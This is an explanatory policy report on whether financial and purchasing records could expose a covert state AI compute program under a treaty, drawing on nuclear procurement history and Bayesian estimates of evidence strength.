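The closest example of a state buyer in the House committee's report is China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Cadence, an American company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying it with chip design software through front companies. The case shows that a state institution's purchases can come to light through its foreign supplier, but not how many similar purchases remain hidden.

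China may also have less need for smugglers than it did in 2024. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licenses for exports of H200 chips to China, and the committee cites reports that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese AI companies. That is four times the number in the smaller covert program. If the state ordered one of these companies to hand over some of its chips, there would be no smuggling case, because the original purchase was legal.

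Chinese companies can rent chips abroad as well. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia as part of a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Those chips have nearly as much computing power as 100,000 H100s. American export controls did not forbid this kind of rental, so investigators looking for illegal exports would have had no reason to pursue it.

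Records of new chip exports may now be better. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Several of the smuggling routes ran through these countries when exporters did not need a license. An application lets officials question the buyer before the chips leave, although a false application could still succeed.

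None of the prosecutions involves a Chinese manufacturer selling chips to a Chinese government buyer. So even an accurate estimate of the share of smugglers caught would be a poor guide to the chance of detecting a program that bought its chips from domestic manufacturers.

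## Have money and purchasing records exposed secret weapons programs before?

Purchasing records have helped governments uncover secret weapons programs, but rarely by themselves. Spies, defectors or inspectors usually found the program, and the records then helped to show what it had bought. The cases here include both failures and successes, but the sample is biased because nobody can study a program that stayed secret.

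### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built the largest known black market in nuclear technology. He had worked in the Netherlands on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In August 1975, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for the inverters that control centrifuge motors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials twice persuaded Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan, because they wanted to keep watching him.

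Khan's sales to Iran, which began around 1987, helped explain the origins of its centrifuge program but did not expose it. About 1995, he had two containers of centrifuge parts sent to Iran from Dubai. The Washington Times (2004) reports that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in suitcases to a guesthouse in Dubai. Because no bank carried the payment, none could report it. Khan's supplies became the foundation of the centrifuge program at Natanz, according to openDemocracy. The public learned about Natanz in 2002 from an Iranian opposition group, and inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003.

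Libya's order was much larger. The country wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan had to buy or make about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. His network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. It also bought controlled components through places with weak export laws and lied about who would use them, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. But the network became harder to hide as it grew. By 2000, American intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya with centrifuge technology, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Libya, part of an official review of American intelligence on banned weapons.

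In autumn 2003, spies learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With German and Italian help, the United States had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. This was the fourth shipment from a factory in Malaysia. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) notes that the ship's papers listed the parts as "used machine parts". A customs officer who saw only those papers would have had little reason to open the containers.

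George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later said that American and British agencies had identified the front companies, finances and factories of Khan's network. He credited spies who had penetrated the network over several years. The spies therefore uncovered the payments as part of their work, and there is little public evidence that a payment led them to Khan.

The captured cargo was very useful in negotiations. Libya had approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, before the seizure, but it was still hiding most of its nuclear work. On October 7, a British intelligence officer confronted Libyan officials with the evidence from the ship. Twelve days later, Libya let American and British experts into the country, and in December it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. As with the invented company Orvane, tracing one order also made others easier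 to find. The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, and the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that South African officials found a system there for operating 1,000 centrifuges.

This success took a long time. Tenet argued that moving against Khan too early would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back. The CIA tried to limit the danger by watching Khan closely, but three shipments had already left the Malaysian factory.

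Analysts also overestimated what Libya could do with its purchases. In 1999, they thought it could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. In 2001, after learning about its new suppliers, they moved the date up to 2007. Inspectors later found that Libya was far from meeting that date. The WMD Commission called it a fundamental error to treat buying parts as proof that a country can make them work. It thought analysts may have made this mistake partly because they received so much information about purchases and so little about engineering.

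### Iraq's purchases before 1991

Iraq bought far more than Libya in the 1980s, and outsiders could see much of its buying. They still missed its main uranium enrichment program, which used electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). In this method, which the Manhattan Project had also used, large magnets separate a beam of uranium into lighter and heavier atoms. Iraq chose it in 1981, partly because most of the equipment was not on any export control list. *EMIS Procurement*, a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info, describes the main foreign purchases.

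| Purchase | Supplier | Amount | What the supplier knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | Six European companies | More than 5,600 tonnes | The shape of the pieces |
| Copper conductors for the magnets' coils | Outokumpu, Finland | About 800 tonnes | That the product was unusually specialized |
| High-voltage power supplies | Seven companies in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States | About 40 | A civilian purpose, at least in one contract |
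| Buildings for the first production plant, at Tarmiya | A Yugoslav state company | Over $100 million | That Iraq would make heavy military equipment there |

A company selling power supplies to Iraq could see little of the program. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 of them, and Iraq bought only 40, less than 3 percent. Iraq copied several of the imported models and built its own, although it still had to buy most of the parts abroad.

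Some suppliers had better clues. One European foundry made six large iron pieces for an Iraqi state company. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from the foundry, including six identical to the Iraqi ones, so the foundry's own order book contained evidence of a hidden customer. The Yugoslav builders noticed that their Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult someone else. They correctly concluded that another organization was behind the plant, but guessed that it was a Western European company.

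At least one payment passed through New York. In December 1988, an Iraqi government agency agreed to buy six power supplies from an American company, Universal Voltronics, for about $1 million. It paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the agreed documents, which went from a bank in Baghdad to Irving Trust in New York. The agency said it wanted the equipment for radio-frequency generators and heating, and the seller found this plausible. Five of the six units had the very stable voltage that EMIS requires, which an enrichment specialist might have noticed but a banker would not.

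The Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), a bank owned by the Italian government, held a much larger set of payment records. Between February 1988 and April 1989, the branch agreed to lend Iraq $2.16 billion for industrial goods. That is more than $5 billion in today's money, about the price of the AI site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. exportcontrols.info's *BNL* explains that the branch hid the loans from its headquarters and from American regulators. The branch had also lent Iraq over $2 billion for food and other farm goods, so the Los Angeles Times' *Loans to Iraq May Have Funded Arms, U.S. Alleges* (1991) gives a total of more than $4 billion.

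The branch issued about 2,500 letters of credit and paid exporters about $800 million directly. It put another $800 million into Iraqi accounts in the United States with little or no paperwork about what Iraq was buying, so even someone with the bank's own files could not have identified the goods bought with about half the money.

American officials raided the branch in August 1989, after employees told them about the loans. The raid gave them records of thousands of purchases, some for Iraq's missile and nuclear programs, almost two years before inspectors uncovered EMIS. But they were investigating a bank fraud, and most of the purchases they could see were civilian. Even a nuclear expert might not have found EMIS in the records, because the Voltronics contract went through other banks.

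The raid cut off Iraq's credit only briefly. In January 1990, BNL agreed to let Iraq use the rest of the loans, about $600 million. The judge in the criminal case later partly blamed American and Italian policy, because both governments had encouraged trade with Iraq. Washington had knowingly approved some sensitive exports. In early 1988, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, it licensed $1.4 million of machine tools and lasers for a buyer that worked for Iraq's Scud missile program and whose stated purposes included repairing rocket casings.

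In November 1990, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a coordinated weapons program. After the Gulf War, defectors and UN inspectors revealed one much larger than any intelligence agency had thought. Iraq admitted to its uranium enrichment work in summer 1991, when inspectors confronted it with evidence. It disclosed more in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the program, defected.

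### The Soviet Union and Syria

The Soviet biological weapons program left even less for foreign investigators to find in purchasing records. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that bans such weapons, then expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to develop vaccines and medicines. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. They learned how large the program was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

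The program could get much of what it needed at home, and its equipment had ordinary uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine. Libya shows how hard it is to identify a weapons program from such purchases alone. Around 2000, American analysts saw Libya buying equipment that could have served a biological weapons program. The suspect sites that inspectors later visited all had legitimate civilian uses, and the WMD Commission could not determine whether there had been an active program.

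Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert with help from North Korea. Israeli intelligence identified it in 2007, and Israel bombed it that September. The building was visible in satellite images, but its plain exterior hid the reactor. The most persuasive evidence the United States later published was a set of photographs taken inside the building.

Syria needed specialist help from abroad, but its main supplier was a government with strong reasons to keep that help secret. Enrichment programs usually involve more detectable purchases than reactors do. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, states have generally needed more foreign help to enrich uranium than to separate plutonium, the other main route to a bomb.

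### The aluminum tubes

American analysts had missed Iraq's program in the 1980s and were determined not to miss the next one. In March 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. They obtained samples when a shipment was intercepted overseas, and a dispute began over what the tubes were for.

Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes that the CIA thought were for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading nuclear specialists, thought they were probably for rockets. In October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and called the tubes "compelling evidence". After the invasion, investigators found no such program and concluded that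 Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter rockets.

Analysts could have discovered this beforehand. The WMD Commission found that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said that they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost nothing Iraq said or did could have changed their minds.

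The tubes Iraq ordered had to be more precise than the rockets seemed to need, which the CIA took as a sign of a nuclear purpose. Investigators later found that Iraqi engineers, afraid of being blamed for inaccurate rockets, had tightened the specifications without working out whether this would help.

Additional evidence made the mistake worse. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The department relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassignment of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The magnets and machines had other uses, and the reports about Niger turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion.

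### North Korea's front companies

North Korea's 2006 nuclear test had already proved that it had a weapons program, so later investigators studied how it obtained money and equipment. A panel of experts working for the UN Security Council spent years on this question. It reported that North Korea used front companies, foreign helpers and its own diplomats, and that North Korean banks still had correspondent accounts abroad (UN Panel of Experts, 2017).

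One of the panel's best-documented cases was Glocom, which sold military radios. It gave an address in the Little India district of Kuala Lumpur, but Malaysian officials told the panel it had never operated in the country. Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia’s shadow* (2025) reports that investigators found several North Koreans in Malaysia with links to Glocom, as well as front companies that shared an address and had made bank transfers for it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the wider network had bank accounts in several Asian countries and the Middle East and paid more than twenty suppliers.

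These records were enough to map much of the network but not to shut it down. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) found that Glocom was still operating after the panel exposed it. It also said financial sanctions were among the most poorly implemented and actively evaded measures against North Korea. According to the South China Morning Post, the panel was also investigating front companies linked to two blacklisted trading firms, Namchongang and Namhung, for nuclear purchases at the time.

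The panel's work ended on April 30, 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the MSMT as a voluntary group. Russia cannot veto it, but neither Russia nor China is a member, and many of the relevant records are in those two countries.

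The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad and that they earned the country $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The high estimate for workers is almost three times the low one. China accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, because the estimate there runs from 20,000 to 70,000.

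North Korea also gets money in ways that banks may never detect. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the team found that the country stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025 and used cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons. The thefts alone would cover the AI program's yearly cost of $1.6 billion.

Publishing such findings can still lead to action. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes how Argentina froze assets and Pakistan opened a legal case after the team reported on North Koreans who work remotely for foreign technology companies. These measures hurt people who helped North Korea earn money, but revealed little about what the country bought for its weapons.

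### When do purchases help?

Purchasing records should help most when a state needs specialist goods from abroad, and mislead most when the goods have ordinary uses. The cases mostly fit this pattern, but Iraq and Syria show that a state can need foreign specialist goods without its purchasing records exposing the program.

| Case | Did it need specialist goods from abroad? | Did the goods have common lawful uses? | What purchases contributed |
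|---|---|---|---|
| Libya's centrifuges | Yes | Few | Proof, once spies were inside the network |
| Iran's centrifuges | Yes | Few | Mostly an explanation of the program's origins |
| Iraq's EMIS program | Yes, for some parts | Many | Almost nothing before the war |
| Soviet biological weapons | Few | Many | Little |
| Syria's reactor | Yes, from North Korea | Few | Little that is public |
| Iraq's aluminum tubes | Yes | Yes, in rockets | A false alarm |
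| North Korea's networks | Yes, for some parts | Many | Maps of companies serving a known program |

Iraq's copper conductors are the clearest exception. They were so specialized that Iraqi officials worried about ordering them, but the Finnish manufacturer apparently never questioned the order. No government controlled the product, and few people were looking for an enrichment method that most countries considered obsolete. Specialist goods expose a program only if somebody knows what they are for and has a reason to ask. In Syria, the supplier knew what it was selling but was helping to keep the program secret.

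The seller's willingness to talk therefore matters as much as the goods. Iraq secretly bought some of its foreign suppliers in the 1980s, and exportcontrols.info says such ownership can be very difficult to detect without inside knowledge. In the Atlanta case, the inside knowledge came from bank employees, and in the Malaysia case it came from spies. Recent AI chip prosecutions look similar, since payment records helped investigators most once they knew whose accounts to examine.

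The older failures may understate what investigators can do now. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared, which is one reason they missed Iraq's program. That failure led to stronger inspection powers (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). The discovery of Khan's network encouraged intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns in trade, financial and shipping data, which they now do with software. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure by the strongest version of the inspection system. However, there have been only a few known attempts to cheat it, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

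### How would AI purchases compare?

AI chips are in one respect much easier to monitor than centrifuge parts, because a state that cannot make advanced chips has to get them from a handful of companies. An ordinary factory in Malaysia could make many of Khan's million parts, but it could not make an H100. The payments are also harder to hide. In hundred-dollar bills, Iran's $3 million would weigh about 30 kilograms, while the $3.5 billion for a secret program's servers would weigh 35 tonnes, and a large server maker would expect payment through a bank.

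The main difficulty is that most buyers of AI chips are doing nothing wrong. Very few organizations have a lawful reason to buy centrifuge rotors, so a single order from an unknown company is alarming. But a program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 0.5 percent of the world's supply, and the rest would go to companies, universities and governments that buy the same products.

This makes AI purchases harder to interpret than the aluminum tubes in an important way. Analysts could have settled the dispute over the tubes by measuring them and comparing them with Iraq's rockets. No measurement can distinguish an illegal H100 from a legal one, because the chips are identical. Investigators have to find out who has the chips, where they are, how many are together and what they are running. Transformers and chillers are even weaker evidence than the chips.

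A suspected AI program would also be harder to confirm on the ground than a nuclear one. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium in a building's dust after the equipment has gone. Chips leave no comparable trace, so inspectors would need to see the machines or records of them while they were still there.

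On the other hand, AI purchases are better evidence of what a state can do than centrifuge purchases are. Libya had centrifuge parts but lacked the engineers to make a working plant. A server arrives ready to run, and any state with an AI industry has people who can use it. Analysts would probably be right to assume that 100,000 chips meant a serious capability, but they would have less time to act. Western agencies watched Khan for decades, while a site of that size could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within a day of starting up. Letting a supplier continue to learn more about its customers would therefore be much riskier.

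A country that had to import its chips would depend, much as Libya did, on foreign suppliers that an intelligence service could watch or infiltrate. A Chinese program that used Huawei's chips would be more like the Soviet biological weapons program, because it could buy mostly at home and hide among many lawful organizations that use the same equipment. Foreign governments would probably need an insider to tell them which Chinese data center was the secret one.

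## How much should such evidence count, and what treaty rules would strengthen it?

Financial evidence would usually give a government reason to suspect a covert program, but not proof of one. How much a clue should count depends on how often it appears when there is a program and how often when there isn't.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an intelligence agency's prior probability that a country is running a covert program, meaning its estimate before it looks at new evidence, is 5 percent. The agency then discovers that a little-known cloud company there has bought far more AI servers than its business can explain. Such a purchase would come to light in 40 percent of cases with a program and 5 percent of cases without one. Purchases like this can happen without a program because some companies smuggle chips for profit or buy too many.

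Imagine 2,000 cases like this. A program exists in 100 of them, and the agency finds the clue in 40 of those. In the other 1,900 cases, it finds the clue in 95. Once the agency has found the clue, the probability of a program is:

40 ÷ (40 + 95) = about 30 percent.

An innocent explanation is still more than twice as likely as a program, although the clue is eight times as likely to appear when a program exists as when one does not. This factor of eight is the clue's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of a program by this ratio gives the same answer more quickly, changing them from 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, to 8 to 19.

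| What the agency has found | Likelihood ratio of the latest finding | Probability of a program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 5% |
| One clue | 8 | 30% |
| A second clue, independent of the first | 8 | 77% |
| A second clue that overlaps with the first | 2 | 46% |
| No clue, after a search for the first one | 0.63 | 3% |

The difference between 77 and 46 percent shows why agencies need to know whether their clues are independent. Investigators of Orvane Data, the invented Malaysian company, found a suspicious shipment to China and a large payment from Hong Kong. They would also find both if Orvane were smuggling servers for a private customer. Suppose that, once investigators know about the shipment, they would find such a payment in 80 percent of cases with a program and 40 percent without. The payment's likelihood ratio is then only 2. Treating the two clues as independent would be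 similar to the mistake American agencies made over Iraq's aluminum tubes, when they let several doubtful purchases support one another.

Finding nothing changes the estimate very little, because the search would miss 60 percent of real programs. If a search caught 90 percent of them, finding nothing would reduce the probability of a secret program from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Innocent states would therefore also benefit from better records.

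Two governments could agree on a clue's likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether a country has a secret AI program. If one initially puts the probability at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, a clue with a ratio of 8 raises their estimates to 7 and 67 percent. They might also disagree about the ratio itself. Researchers could measure how often a clue appears in innocent cases by running the search on companies known to be honest, but they have no covert AI programs on which to measure how often it appears in guilty ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can detect by combining all their methods.

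### What happens when software screens everyone?

Suppose software checks 100,000 companies, ten of which are buying for a covert program. If it flags 40 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent companies, its list will contain four covert buyers and about 1,000 innocent companies. Each company on the list would then have about a 0.4 percent chance of being a covert buyer. If each took one analyst two weeks to check, the whole list would take 40 analysts about a year.

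A second test with the same error rates, based on unrelated records, would cut the innocent suspects to ten, but it would also miss more than half of the remaining real ones, leaving only one or two.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, tested this kind of screening on nuclear trade in a two-year pilot project with C4ADS. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* concludes that machine learning and public data can expose illicit nuclear deals. Illicit deals in AI chips are harder to detect because the chips have far more lawful buyers.

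The list is much shorter when investigators start with companies they already have concerns about. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. At $35,000 each, $4.6 billion would buy about 130,000 H100-equivalents. A company of that size could supply an entire covert program, but it could also be supplying many ordinary customers.

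False alarms may become more common. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. If forged invoices and fake companies made the clue in the example appear in 20 percent of innocent cases instead of 5, its ratio would drop from 8 to 2, and finding it would raise the probability only to about 10 percent. A government could also plant such clues to make a rival look guilty.

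### How much could China hide?

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down the race to superhuman AI. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

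The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the group's proposed policies well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes those policies. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides could audit.

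In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The range is therefore:

200 million × 0.001 = 200,000

200 million × 0.014 = 2.8 million.

The median is about 1.5 million. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million are 20,000 to 280,000, a range that includes a program with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million hidden chips is much higher, about 5 percent of today's total. Two cooperating governments could presumably trace more chips than outside researchers can.

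The estimate is about unambiguous evidence, so it allows for Washington noticing missing chips or odd payments and becoming suspicious. In the earlier example, an American agency could be 46 or even 77 percent sure and still lack unambiguous evidence.

The estimate also covers only what China could hold when the deal begins, not its chance of keeping the chips hidden afterward. The group thinks, but isn't sure, that other countries would very likely discover a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size it assumes in one version of the scenario. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are confident that no covert project remains, partly because they have reliable lie detectors, which real governments can't count on having.

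How quickly others would need to find the program depends on what the treaty allows. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, monitored companies keep improving their AI, so a small secret project falls behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) provides one of the underlying estimates, that rapid AI-driven progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. If that held for another factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower. If a treaty instead stopped all frontier research, the same number of chips would be more dangerous because nobody would be pulling ahead of the secret project.

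These are informed guesses, and Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Open questions include whether companies can prevent the theft of their models and how much a project could gain by training on the outputs of better models. Either theft or such training could let a covert project catch up much faster than its chips alone would suggest.

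### Making sellers report large orders

In this estimate, China's diversion begins a year before the deal, so some of the most useful records would date from before any treaty required reporting. A treaty could require chip sellers to hand over several years of past orders as well as report new ones. The Institute for Progress already recommends that BIS track sales of American chips. That would be worth doing even without a treaty, because nobody can reliably reconstruct missing sales records years later.

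For new orders, each seller could report the buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers to a treaty body, and each buyer could report what arrived. Servers that appeared in only one set of reports would need an explanation. Honest buyers would be easier to clear, so the purchases that remained suspicious would be stronger evidence. If the reports reduced the chance of finding the clue where there is no secret program from 5 percent to 1 percent, the clue's likelihood ratio would rise from 8 to 40. Finding it would then raise the probability of a program from 5 percent to 68 percent.

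The reporting threshold would be a compromise. If the world's existing chips had been sold in lots of 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the strictest draft treaty, the sales would have generated more than 1.2 million reports. Lots of 1,000 would have generated about 20,000 reports. With a higher threshold, the treaty body would have to add up smaller purchases by the same owner, which brings back the problem of finding out who owns each company.

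These reports would work better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, since Beijing can tell Huawei what to report. The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this by placing auditors in chip factories to check that new chips go to monitored data centers. Transformers and chillers have many ordinary buyers, so their sellers would only need to keep records and produce them on request.

Chip companies would object that the reports reveal their customers and prices. Governments could also misuse the register. The United States could search it for Chinese buyers who had broken American export controls but not the treaty, and China could learn which American agencies were buying chips and where they kept them. The treaty body could reduce this risk by keeping the details sealed and telling governments only about orders that did not match. The register would still be an attractive target for spies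 and hackers.

### Auditing companies and declaring budgets

Sales reports do not cover what happens to chips after delivery. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing it uses, with details of each job, and that auditors check the logs. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown at known AI companies, but the same logs could reveal that a company had lent its chips to the state.

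Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. At a company with 2 million H100-equivalents, that error could still hide 120,000 of them, enough for a covert program. Auditors could reduce the error by comparing the logs with the company's purchases and electricity bills, since a company that falsified one record would have to falsify the others to match.

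These audits would expose some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, including which experiments it runs and how much computing power it gives them. A rival could try to recruit an auditor, and a government could use an audit to harass a company it disliked. Detailed logs could also reveal how customers use the company's AI, so auditors would need a way to check the logs without reading people's conversations. Spy agencies that rent computing power would want an exemption, which a violator could use to hide its program. Above all, the auditors have to be independent of the state, because an audit by a Chinese firm that answers to Beijing would be poor evidence about a dishonest government, even though it would be good evidence about a dishonest company.

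Budget declarations would add less. Each state would declare its total spending on AI computing, including secret and extrabudgetary spending, but a government already breaking the treaty would readily submit a false figure. A declaration requirement would still make an undeclared purchase a violation in itself. Investigators who found a secret order for $500 million of servers would only have to show that the state had left it out of its declaration, not what the servers were doing.

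The main objection to declarations is military secrecy, because a detailed figure for intelligence agencies would show rivals how fast the agencies' computing power was growing. A less detailed figure would be more acceptable but would make a missing order harder to find. Governments could abuse the declarations by citing a rival's total to justify raising their own spending. Declarations would also constrain open countries more than closed ones. States would do better to declare how many chips they have, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check a budget.

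### Protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal where a site is and what its chips are doing, which payment records usually don't show. Scher and Thiergart list whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors among the ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. They think governments could start using these methods within a year.

Small changes in people's willingness to talk could make a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a program and that each has a 0.01 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

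1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 10 percent.

If protection raised each person's chance of disclosing the program to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would do so would be 63 percent. If automation cut the staff to 420, that would fall to 34 percent. The individual chances are invented, and the calculation treats people as independent, although those who work together face the same threats and may share the same loyalty. Even so, a state would find it hard to be sure that everyone would stay silent.

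A written right to report a secret program would do little to protect an engineer whose own government was running it. The engineer would also need a way to contact inspectors without going through that government, a country willing to take them in, and help for family members who would otherwise face punishment. The government would call these protections an invitation to treason. Companies would worry that employees could take trade secrets with them, and some employees would do so.

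Informants could also lie for a reward or a visa, and a hostile intelligence service could send someone with an invented story. Inspectors can use financial records to check these accounts. An engineer who worked at a secret site may know which company serviced the chillers or who delivered the servers, while an impostor would have to guess. If rewards depended on such details proving true, false reports would be less attractive. An honest report would also be fairly independent of a suspicious payment, so the two together could be much stronger evidence than two records of the same purchase.

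### Inspections based on financial clues

Visiting a site is the surest way to settle a suspicion, and for some violations it would be the only way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years, partly by installing special hardware there. Inspectors can't install hardware in a data center they don't know about, so financial clues would be most useful for finding undisclosed sites.

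The evidence needed for a visit depends on the cost of being wrong. If missing a real program does ten times as much harm as a needless inspection, a visit is worthwhile whenever the probability of a program is above:

1 ÷ (1 + 10) = about 9 percent.

In the opening example, a single clue with a ratio of 8 would pass that test, but a name from the list of 1,004 screened companies, with its 0.4 percent chance, would not. Before asking for a visit, the treaty body could request an explanation, then invoices and delivery records, and many innocent companies could clear themselves that way. It would have to set short deadlines, because a guilty state could use the time to move its chips.

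An inspection that finds nothing would not rule out a secret program, because the inspectors might have gone to the wrong building or arrived too late. Suppose the probability of a secret program was 77 percent beforehand and an inspection would find a real one nine times out of ten. If the inspectors found nothing, the probability would still be 25 percent. The accused state would understandably see this remaining suspicion as unfair.

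Governments could also request inspections to look inside a rival's military bases or to disrupt its companies. A treaty could limit how many requests each state made and charge the requesting state for visits that found nothing. It could also let the host cover unrelated equipment, as long as inspectors could still count the chips and measure the site's electricity use. Hosts would try to cover more than the treaty allowed, and inspectors would struggle to tell an underground command center with unrelated secrets from one that contained a forbidden data center. Companies would mostly worry about downtime and the privacy of their customers' data, so the treaty would need to bar inspectors from copying files.

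None of these rules has to catch every program. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who argue that a cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught is high enough. If the chance is 40 percent, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 times what the state expects to gain. This is a sensible way to think about sanctions, but it may fail with a government that expects superhuman AI to protect it from any punishment.

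### When the proof has to stay secret

An intelligence agency may be nearly certain that a program exists but unable to convince others without revealing evidence it needs to protect. If it publishes an intercepted message, the state will stop using that channel. If it shows an invoice that only six people had seen, its source may be identified and imprisoned. An ally that provided the information may not allow its release. Banks' suspicious activity reports are also confidential.

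Publishing evidence shows the violator which traces it has left, so an intelligence agency has to weigh the value of one accusation against the information its source could still provide. The accused state can also deny the accusation and call the evidence a forgery.

Purchase records offer a partial solution. If a spy named a front company, the agency could ask a friendly government for that company's invoices and customs entries, then show those in public. The cargo of the BBC China served a similar purpose in the talks with Libya.

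Outsiders should still be careful with records that an agency has selected, because they would need to know how it found the company. A suspicious payment would strongly support the accusation if a well-placed spy had already named the company. But if software picked the company out of 100,000, a thousand innocent ones might look just as suspicious. An agency protecting a spy could not reveal how it found the company, and a dishonest government could present one of the thousand as if a spy had named it.

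A small panel of experts from several countries could examine the full file in private and say only whether it justified an inspection. The accused state would object that it could not answer evidence it had not seen, and the agency that supplied the file would worry that a panel member might reveal its source. But if the inspectors then found undeclared chips, the case would no longer depend on the secret file.
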